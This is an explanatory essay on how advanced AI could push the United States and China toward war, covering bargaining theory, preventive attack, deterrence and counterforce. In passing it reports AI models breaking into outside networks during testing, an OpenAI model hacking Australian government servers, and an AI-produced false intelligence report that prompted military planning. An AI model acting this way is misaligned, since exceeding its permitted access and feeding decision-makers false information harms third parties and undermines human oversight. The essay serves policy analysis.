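# How advanced AI could lead to great-power war, and how far the response decides the outcome

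## The question and the routes from AI to war

Many people who study AI and international security think that rapid progress in AI could make war between major powers more likely, above all between the United States and China. Advanced AI could also favor peace, by making states richer, so that they have more to lose in a war, and by helping leaders read a rival's strength correctly, so that they are less likely to stumble into one. The worry is mostly about the transition, because the gains may reach one state well before another and the change may come too fast for anyone to follow. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good), focuses on the speed of change during a "takeoff", a period in which AI capabilities rise very quickly. It argues that people may not grasp what the latest technologies mean for strategy, and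 that they will understand next year's even less. With no similar episode to learn from, leaders could make big errors while acting in ways that look reasonable at the time.

A great power is a state with the military and economic weight to shape world politics. Today that chiefly means the United States and China, with Russia as a nuclear equal. A great-power war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more such states. A cyberattack or a collision at sea falls short of such a war, though either could escalate into one.

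Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Many leaders of the companies that build the strongest models expect capabilities to keep rising predictably with more data and computing power. If that happens, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*, though Segal adds that this is not a given and that other researchers are more sceptical. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely to mean AI in general. The term has this broader meaning in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026, which Lonergan (2026) treats as a dialogue about AI in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

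Much of the fear concerns who develops advanced AI first. A state that develops a technology before its rival gains a first-mover advantage, whose value depends on how long it lasts. Strategists call a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others a decisive strategic advantage. Politicians have talked in these terms for years. The World Economic Forum (2018) cited both Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race "will become the ruler of the world" and Elon Musk's warning that the race was the most likely cause of a third world war. Lonergan quotes Donald Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

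A leader who believes this has a motive to attack early, either preventively or pre-emptively. A state attacks preventively when it expects to be weaker later, and pre-emptively when it thinks the other side is about to strike. Suppose a country learns that in two years its neighbour will finish an AI system that can track all the country's missile submarines. If it bombs the neighbour's data centre this year, while the neighbour has no plan to attack anyone, the bombing is preventive. If it sees the neighbour fuelling missiles and fires first, the strike is pre-emptive. In the first case the two countries have two years to negotiate, and the hard part is finding a promise about the future that both can trust. In the second they may have minutes, and much depends on whether the neighbour really was about to launch.

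### Where the question came from

Stein-Perlman (2021), in *Great Power Conflict*, imagined a catastrophic war in 2030 or 2040, asked what had caused it, and reported finding almost nothing written on the subject. The post describes itself as a brainstorm and now carries the label "No longer endorsed", so it is a record of where the discussion stood in 2021 and carries little weight as an argument today. It is still a useful list. To keep the reasoning general, *Great Power Conflict* gives its two great powers the names "Albania" and "Botswana", and sorts eight scenarios by what drives them:

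- Tension between the two states. Albania attacks because it thinks Botswana will soon be much more powerful. Or Albania tries to sabotage Botswana's AI programme or armed forces during an arms race, and Botswana hits back. Or Albania demands that Botswana stop building huge AI systems and accept outside checks, Botswana ignores the demand, and Albania attacks.
- Politics inside one state. Albania's leaders want to dominate other countries, or a faction that hates Botswana gains control of policy, or Albania suffers an attack or a leak and wrongly blames Botswana.
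- Pressure on many states at once. The means to devastate civilisation spread beyond the major nuclear powers, every government is afraid, and one or two do something reckless.
- Accident. Weapons stand on hair trigger, complex systems interact faster than humans can understand, and Albania automatically launches a "counterattack" against an attack that never happened.

The post also lists conditions that would make all of these worse, including falling trust, uncertainty about which state is stronger, and existing conflicts that could spread. After a reader pointed out that the first scenario described preventive war rather than pre-emption, Stein-Perlman corrected the wording. Another reader objected that talk of what "states" want obscures a lot, since private companies and separate government agencies have offensive hacking abilities of their own. Events in 2026 supported this objection,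 when AI models belonging to companies broke into outsiders' computer networks.

Governments were voicing related fears at the time. Lonergan cites a Chinese position paper, also from 2021, that listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI. By 2025 researchers had begun to fill the gap. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) brought specialists on war and arms control to the subject. They included James Fearon, whose explanation of why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off underlies much of the theory of preventive war.

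The fullest successor to the 2021 list came from four researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation: Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. Their 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, examines six pathways:

- AI gives a state large military or economic advantages, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
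- Leaders fear that a rival will gain such advantages and consider attacking to stop it.
- AI lowers the human and material cost of fighting, so the barriers to aggression look lower.
- Economic and social upheaval tempts leaders to deflect frustration at home by aggression abroad.
- AI takes military actions that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control, and starts or worsens a crisis.
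- AI tools that advise leaders give them wrong or very hawkish advice.

The four researchers think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders have tended to manage crises and avoid escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises lower the risk further. This is a serious argument, because these restraints have held through many earlier changes in technology, but it fails if AI weakens them. Bad advice from a machine could mislead the leaders who are supposed to manage a crisis, and AI that exposed hidden nuclear forces could undermine deterrence.

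A more sceptical essay, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon and that the danger lies in human decisions. It is wry about the alarm expressed by the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin*'s symbolic judgement of how close the world is to catastrophe. In 2026 the *Bulletin* moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, its closest ever. The clock stood at 12 minutes in the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

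Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could amplify the blind spots in human judgement, speed up a spiral of escalation, and overload leaders with information during a crisis. A human still makes the fatal decision in their account, so they are closer to the view above than the title suggests. They differ from it on how much AI changes the odds that the human decides badly.

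### Six routes

Both lists include preventive attack and accidents. Misplaced blame appears only in the 2021 post, and bad advice to leaders appears only in the RAND article. Neither list includes Taiwan, which matters because of the chips made there. Together with the events of 2026, the lists suggest six routes from AI to great-power war.

- Preventive attack. A state expects a rival's AI to leave it much weaker, doubts any promise the rival makes about how it will use that strength, and strikes while it still can.
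- Fear of losing the nuclear deterrent. A nuclear power feels safe when it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If it came to believe that AI could find or disable its hidden forces, it might spread them out, put them on higher alert or use them early, even if the belief was mistaken.
- Faster or worse decisions in a crisis. AI shortens the time in which leaders must choose, or feeds them false or one-sided information.
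- An AI incident blamed on a rival. A system does damage that no government ordered, and the victim takes it for a deliberate attack.
- The contest over chips and Taiwan. Factories on the island make most of the world's advanced AI chips, China claims the island as its own, and the United States restricts China's access to the chips. AI raises the value of a place over which the two powers might already fight.
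- Domestic upheaval. AI destroys jobs or unsettles politics faster than a government can cope, and its leaders look for an enemy abroad.

One of these routes can lead to another, for example through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. If China put its largest data centres under military guard for fear of sabotage, American analysts could take the guards as a sign that the data centres had a military purpose. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first. The second route threatens it most plainly, but a misread incident could also threaten it if both sides were already on alert.

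An incident in spring 2026 was something like a warning about two of the routes. During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) traces the false report to the use of AI. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) adds that the analyst behind the report worked for Special Operations Command and had used a large language model, and that the military was preparing to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's headline goes beyond the known facts, since the account comes from unnamed sources and a boarding at sea is still several steps from a war. But it is a real case in which people passed on an AI error and the military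 began planning action against another nuclear power as a result.

The other warning concerns incidents that no government ordered. According to Biddle, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine testing. News that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) uses the episode to raise the question of what would follow if such a system started a war that no one wanted. An intrusion by an American company's model into a Chinese ministry would have been much harder to explain away than one into the servers of Australia, an American ally.

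### The range of outcomes

The very bad outcomes range from a large conventional war between great powers to a nuclear exchange. *Great Power Conflict* lists human extinction and the collapse of civilisation among the possible effects, though it says the weapons of 2021 probably could not directly cause extinction and treats future weapons as the greater concern. It also describes a less obvious harm, which is that a war would change when superintelligence arrives and in what kind of world. In a very good outcome, the great powers would stay at peace through the arrival of very capable AI, no state would use a lead in AI to dominate the rest, and the gains in wealth and health would spread widely enough that no major power saw fighting as its best remaining choice.

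Most of the possibilities lie between peace and great-power war. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios for a world with AGI. In one, "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. A long armed standoff would be costly and dangerous, but still far better than a great-power war.

As of December 2026 the United States leads in AI, and how closely China follows depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall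 behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described the opposite trend in late November, with Chinese models at risk of falling up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Scores can be close even when one country is several months behind. The published signs conflict on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, which matters more for war than its size because a preventive attack depends on what a government expects to happen next.

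No great powers have fought a war over AI, so researchers cannot estimate how often it happens from past cases and must rely on indirect evidence. Theories of bargaining explain why states sometimes fight even when both would lose by it. Game models put numbers on the choices in a race, though the results depend on the numbers chosen. Historical wars and near misses are real cases, but they involved other technologies. In exercises, experienced people play out invented crises, and in experiments, researchers vary one thing at a time and watch how people or language models respond. Nobody in either setting faces the consequences of a real war. The events of 2026 are real, but they are few and partly known through anonymous accounts. Support from several of these kinds of evidence is some reason to take a route seriously, provided they do not all start from the same assumption about what AI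 will be able to do.

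## Bargaining theory and preventive attack

War takes lives and money from both sides, which makes it hard to explain. Suppose Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a long war. If Weakville handed over 80% of what was in dispute, Strongland would get as much as it could expect to win by fighting, and both would avoid the losses of war. Delaney uses this example in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* to introduce James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which gives three reasons why states might fail to strike such a bargain even when their leaders act rationally.

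One reason bargaining can fail is private information. Each state knows more than its rival about its own weapons and willingness to suffer, and each may gain by exaggerating. According to Delaney, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same fighters over a parade more than once so that foreign observers would overcount them. If Strongland thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a war and Weakville thinks the odds are even, they may find no deal that both accept.

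The thing in dispute may also be indivisible, like a holy site. Fearon thought this a weak explanation for war, since states usually have other things to trade and could even draw lots. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* mostly agrees, but suggests that AI might create new disputes of this kind, for example if one government opposed anyone building powerful AI and another was set on building it. Even those two could in principle compromise on how powerful to let the systems become.

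The last reason, the commitment problem, matters most for AI. A bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. No court can enforce agreements between great powers. They keep them partly because they will have to deal with each other again, and a state that cheats can expect to be punished later. As *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out, this deterrent fails if one state gets so far ahead that nobody can punish it.

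### A worked example of shifting power

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize that yields 1 unit of benefit every year, forever. A unit received next year is worth 0.9 units today (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 units today. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good, and each side loses 1 unit by fighting.

If each side has an even chance of winning and nothing is going to change, A and B can each expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from a war. War would waste the other 2 units, so any split that gives each side more than 4 is better for both than fighting.

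Now suppose that B is developing a technology that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.2 from next year onward. A can still attack today and expect 4. If A waits, B can give it at most this year's entire benefit, which is 1. Next year, fighting will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to A, so B will have no reason to offer more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is less than 4, so A attacks.

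B would be willing to promise A more. Like A, it expects only 4 from a war today, so it would do better to give A half the prize permanently. But both know that B will be strong enough to break the promise next year. Hard bargaining by A would not solve the problem either. Even if A could capture everything that peace saves next year, it would get 3 then instead of 1, and waiting would be worth 3.7, still less than the 4 it expects from attacking now.

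A smaller shift or a more expensive war changes the result:

| | A's chance next year | Cost of war to A | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | at most 1.9 | A attacks |
| Small shift | 0.45 | 1 | 4 | up to 4.15 | Peace |
| Costly war | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | at least 1, if B concedes this year's benefit | Peace |

If war costs 1, peace holds unless the fall goes below about 0.43. If the fall is to 0.2, peace holds only if war costs more than 4.

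The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.2 over six years, by 0.05 a year, B could prevent war each year by compensating A, because one year's benefit would be enough to make up for that year's loss of strength. The same fall in one step would lead to war. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* describes the declining state's general choice as one between a costly war on good terms now and an efficient peace on bad terms later.

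The numbers are only illustrative. The example also treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out leaders who make mistakes under stress, or who would gain from a war while others suffered the losses.

### Four variables for AGI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines whether AGI could put two real states in the position of A and B. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the shift in power that a state expects, how well preventive action would work, what the state would lose by taking it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

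**The expected shift.** Its size depends on what AGI can do. Mueller, one of the contributors to the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists four advantages that advocates of the technology expect:

- military and cyber power that other states could not resist
- defences that would hold even against a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to transform the distribution of power
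- tools for manipulating a rival's political system

Any of these could be equivalent to a fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Estimates of how likely such an advantage is differ widely. Delaney puts the chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that it was under 10%, arguing that almost none of the imagined weapons would reliably stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

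The speed of the shift depends largely on how quickly AI spreads through an economy and its armed forces. If it spreads slowly, as most technologies have, the state that is behind can hope to catch up, and the situation resembles the six-year version of the example. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and the gains reach the armed forces quickly, it resembles the one-step version. Mueller thinks big economies and militaries would need more than a few years to absorb AGI, which would put the world nearer the six-year version.

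The risk of war also depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, and a lead that short could justify a war only if the leader could turn it into a permanent advantage before the rival caught up. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* draws some reassurance from an argument Samuel Huntington made in 1958. He argued that war is more likely in a race over quantity, where a state can build up a lasting lead, than in a race over quality, where one breakthrough can change who is ahead and nobody leads for long. The Metasophist expects AI progress to be mainly qualitative. That looks doubtful, because progress has depended heavily on computing power and data, and a state with many more chips than its rival could stay ahead for years.

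**Whether an attack would work.** A strike on a data centre would settle much less than the war in the example, which decides for good who owns the prize. The rival would still have its researchers and their knowledge. If it could rebuild in a year, the attack would have delayed it by a year at most and made it more hostile. An attack works best against a programme that depends on a few large sites, which is why Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. But the attacker has other possible targets. Mueller's list includes chip factories, power stations, the models themselves, and the people who build or fund them.

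**What an attack would cost.** An all-out war between nuclear powers could cost more than any prize is worth, and Fearon argued in 2025 that AGI would probably not change this. A much lower cost can be enough to prevent an attack. In the last row of the table, war costs A less than half the prize's value, and A still does better by waiting. Some historical evidence also suggests that cost matters. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examined twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and found that, in most of them, war was likely if the declining state had a strategy of manoeuvre, which aims at a quick victory, and unlikely if it could only expect a war of attrition.

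But a preventive attack could also be a cyberattack, a fire at a substation or the murder of a researcher, rather than an invasion or a missile strike. Some of these are cheap and hard to trace. Mueller notes that if a state has almost nothing to lose by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even when the attack will probably fail. The threat of retaliation in kind would also do little to deter a state that was losing the race, since it could come out ahead if it lost its own weaker AI programme but its rival lost a stronger one. The risk that such an attack leads to great-power war depends on how the victim responds.

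**Whether conflict looks inevitable.** A attacks in the example because it expects B to use its new strength to the full. If A believed that B would keep sharing the prize fairly, it would wait. Delaney makes the same point about AI, arguing that a rival's superintelligence would not be intolerable in itself, and that a country that could guarantee to share the resulting wealth and leave others alone would be far less frightening than a nuclear war. Existing hostility therefore matters a great deal, and two friendly states could go through the same shift in power without either considering war.

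A state might not even be able to guarantee what its own AI will do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that people could lose control of AI altogether in an arms race. If leaders in Beijing thought this was likely to happen in an American laboratory, a sincere promise from Washington would not reassure them.

### What leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for how these pressures might lead to war, and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. In the passages Clark quotes, they say the risk of preventive attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from getting there first. Mistaken beliefs can also create this risk, because a government that wrongly expects to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 has the same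 reason to attack as one that is right.

There is some evidence that such beliefs affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that, in RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response from the US government, though not necessarily an attack. Such beliefs also appear in official advice. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, and Chinese leaders can read that recommendation too.

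Clark sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the world may make them more willing to attack a rival's programme, but keeping them uninformed hardly seems better. Any safety that came from their ignorance would be fragile, because leaders who had not thought about powerful AI before it appeared would have to learn about it during a crisis, when they had the least time to find an alternative to force.

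Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A leader can also be a declining power if it expects its rival to catch up. Suppose B already has its new technology and a 0.8 chance of winning, and A will be back to 0.5 next year. B can expect 7 from attacking now. If it waits, it can count on no more than 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 4.6, so it attacks. A leader with AGI also knows roughly what it has, whereas a state attacking to prevent AGI relies on a forecast. Since the United States leads in AI, the danger may come from an American attempt to stay ahead as well as from a Chinese attempt to avoid falling behind.

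### How well states can see each other's AI

Unlike A and B, the United States and China do not know each other's strength exactly, and AI makes it harder for them to find out. Delaney notes that satellites can show how many tanks a country has and give a fair idea of its data centres, but cannot show which algorithms are running inside them. Each side's strength also becomes harder to judge as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. A well-placed spy in the rival's leading project would help a lot.

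Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 collection, is more hopeful about tracking computing power, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. Yet even knowing where every chip is would leave a good deal unknown, because a country can run a data centre in another country, it is hard to verify what a given chip is doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

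States can sometimes solve the problem of private information by demonstrating their capabilities. A government that tests a missile in public makes its threats easier to believe. With AI, a demonstration may weaken the capability it reveals. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes a state that has a technological advantage but cannot use it in small ways without giving its adversaries a chance to study it and respond. If a new method of breaking into networks works only until the victim repairs the flaw, its owner has to hide it, and a rival that does not know about it may demand too much.

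The Metasophist argues that if advanced AI can work undetected inside a rival's systems, a non-aggression pact becomes very difficult to enforce, because neither side would know whether the other had broken it.

More openness would probably help, but it can backfire. Delaney points out that a country might learn its rival is further ahead than it had thought. The worked example has no secrets, and A attacks because it knows exactly what will happen if it waits.

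### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when countries know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. AI progress is harder to measure from outside than a missile arsenal, because it sits in data, private code and company computers. Companies may also follow timetables that their governments do not control, which makes a country's intentions harder to read. Kreps compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Faster development that governments could follow would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement. Kreps also hopes that AGI, once it existed, would help forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

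Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners. In 2023 some of them held a new model back for months before releasing it. By 2025 outside testers typically got days or weeks, and the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors dropped theirs. Governments would face similar pressure. During the Cold War they had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up contacts between their armed forces, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this a preemptive war, though by the usual definition it is preventive.

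Kreps worries mainly about private information, while Brundage's main worry about war is a shift in power too fast for anyone to adjust to. In the worked example, speed alone can turn peace into war. A faster race would therefore have to remove a lot of uncertainty to be worth the risk, and it is not clear why it would remove any. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to see test results, the amount of computing power in use and other signs of progress. The argument depends mainly on that openness, which speed does not produce. A state in a close race has obvious reasons to hide its progress, and Kreps concedes that a state may suffer if it opens up and its rival does not.

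They also assume very different timelines. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If that pace continues, the ambiguous period will not be very long anyway, so hurrying through it would gain little.

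The Metasophist makes a different case for speed. If one state's AI improved itself so fast that nobody could compete, a weaker state would not start a war because it would have no hope of winning. If a newcomer were about to overtake the established power, fear of nuclear retaliation would deter the established power from attacking. Slow progress, by contrast, could leave several rivals unsure of one another's hidden abilities. But peace in the fast case would depend on one state dominating the others, which is what they would fear in the first place. It would also require them not to panic while they could still act.

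*AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slowdown, if one can be achieved, but cautions against temporary pauses, because some states might carry on in secret and progress could be more explosive when work resumed. In terms of the example, a lasting slowdown breaks one big shift into several small ones, while a pause may only postpone the big shift unless governments use the time to agree on what they will do when it comes.

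### Uncertainty as a restraint

Doubt about what AI will do can also keep leaders from attacking. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarizes a study of how states might respond to a rival's lead in AGI. It says uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is. They would face the consequences of attacking a nuclear power immediately, even though the threat they meant to prevent might never appear.

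The example gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose A does not know whether B's technology will work. With probability q it will cut A's chance of winning to 0.2, and otherwise the chance will stay at 0.5. A will find out next year. If war costs 1, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4), or 4.6 − 2.7q, against 4 for attacking now. A attacks if q is above about 0.22, so a one-in-four chance of the bad outcome is enough. If war costs 3, A waits unless q is above about 0.44. Uncertainty thus restrains open war, which has a high cost, much more than sabotage, which may seem to have a low one.

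Governments may also fail to see a threat, or may prefer a response other than attack. One reader of Delaney's essay expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses emerging so gradually that rivals would think of it more like computers than nuclear weapons. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A Chinese government that thought this way would spy on the American laboratories and want them to keep working.

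## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

How far AI could shift power between the United States and China depends heavily on nuclear weapons. Even with better drones and hackers, a country would gain very little from winning a war if the loser could still destroy its cities. A lead in AI would give one nuclear power dominance over another only if it also neutralised the other's nuclear forces.

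Nuclear powers guard against this by making sure some of their weapons would survive any attack. They hide submarines in the ocean, move missile launchers by road, bury missiles in hardened silos and disperse their bombers. In a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains that before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its armed forces and of the economy behind them. North Korea has a tiny economy and 2% of China's population, yet no major power could safely invade it. Fearon compares the older kind of great-power conflict to a wrestling match and the nuclear kind to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. War remains possible, and becomes more likely the more both sides care, as they might over Taiwan.

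### What an attacker would have to do

In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could find and destroy all the enemy's weapons before they fire, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to launch. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived.

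Partial success would give an attacker little protection. If 200 warheads survive and a defence stops 95% of them, 10 still arrive, and each could devastate a city. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 200, the defence would need a 99.97% chance of stopping each one.

An attacker would do better to combine the methods. China has about 600 warheads, according to AI Frontiers. Suppose all of them are ready to launch, and the defence has the same independent chance of stopping each warhead that survives the first strike:

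| Destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Stopped by the defence | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 200 | 95% | 10 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 60 | 95% | 3 | 5% |
| 98% | 12 | 95% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 98% | 12 | 99% | 0.12 | 89% |

Even in the last row, a leader who ordered the attack would accept an 11% chance of losing at least one city. Real failures would also be correlated, since a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool many, so the attacker could not count on a result near the average.

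### Fearon's case that deterrence will hold

Fearon argues that AGI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence possible. His first reason is that the attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons at almost the same moment, relying on thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as planned. The attacker could tolerate only a few failures. As a rough illustration, an operation with 1,000 steps that all had to succeed, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time.

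The attacker also couldn't test the plan realistically. A first strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to make it fail, so planners couldn't watch it run every day and fix what goes wrong, as engineers can with an air traffic system. AGI might produce better simulations, but these would still rest on assumptions, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether their forecasts were accurate or badly misleading. This is a strong point because it holds however intelligent the system is. Even if an AGI's plan really was 99% likely to work, the AGI would have to persuade a president to risk several cities on an estimate nobody could check. A long record of accurate forecasts in other areas might win it some trust, but probably not enough for that.

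The defender, meanwhile, has many ways to make the task harder, some of them cheap:

- Decoys. Dummy launchers and other tricks multiply the number of things an attacker has to find and identify. Fearon draws here on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any possible computer.
- Randomisation. If a commander privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out.
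- Air-gapping. The defender can keep the computers that control its weapons physically separate from outside networks, and put its codes on paper.
- Other means of delivery. Some missiles can change course unpredictably. Russia, partly in response to American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.

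The last of these would be an alarming way to keep the peace, and Fearon accepts that a race to restore the deterrent could itself be dangerous. He also accepts that no countermeasure would help if AGI could brainwash a country's officers or leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in that case. He complains that people who can imagine any power for AGI will always have an answer to any defence, which makes it impossible to discuss policy sensibly.

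If Fearon is right, fear of a rival's AGI does not justify a preventive attack or a frantic race. He expects the larger dangers to come from individuals and small groups, who could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread propaganda that destroys the trust a society needs to act together. If everyone could make and release a deadly pathogen, he points out, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Washington and Beijing would share an interest in preventing this, as Washington and Moscow did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the biology involved would be much harder to police, because it has so many peaceful uses. These dangers could also lead to great-power war if one government blamed another for an epidemic that a small group had started.

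### The case that superintelligence could break it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known opposing view in "The Free World Must Prevail," section IIId of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a two-year lead would bring complete dominance, and a lead of a few months might be enough.

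Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. This is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a conventional war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. His other example is an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99%. At that rate, three missiles would still have got through, which was tolerable only because they were not nuclear.

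In a thought experiment from OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired. They do not predict this, and report that the case for AI speeding up science is growing stronger, but that there are very few measurements of the effect and no sound way to project it.

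*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more modest argument that needs no new physics. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine, lasers can detect one down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. Extremely accurate missiles could use small warheads, which might reduce deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against striking first. In Pimpale's view, the cost of overcoming deterrence is its main protection. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, a rival can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

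However, that example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, and the article forecasts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the two prices level. In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes of "orders of magnitude". Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on the article's own figures. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies it examines, so costs would fall two- or threefold if AI did all of that work for free. The rest of the fall would have to come from production. Pimpale expects savings there because a component may cost far more than its parts. For example, a $100,000 star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

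Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the planet at any given moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to be sure of destroying a single North Korean missile, and an enemy could overwhelm the system by launching many missiles from one place. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. Closing a gap that wide would take something like the robot factories that Aschenbrenner imagines, not just cheaper engineering.

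### What each side has to assume

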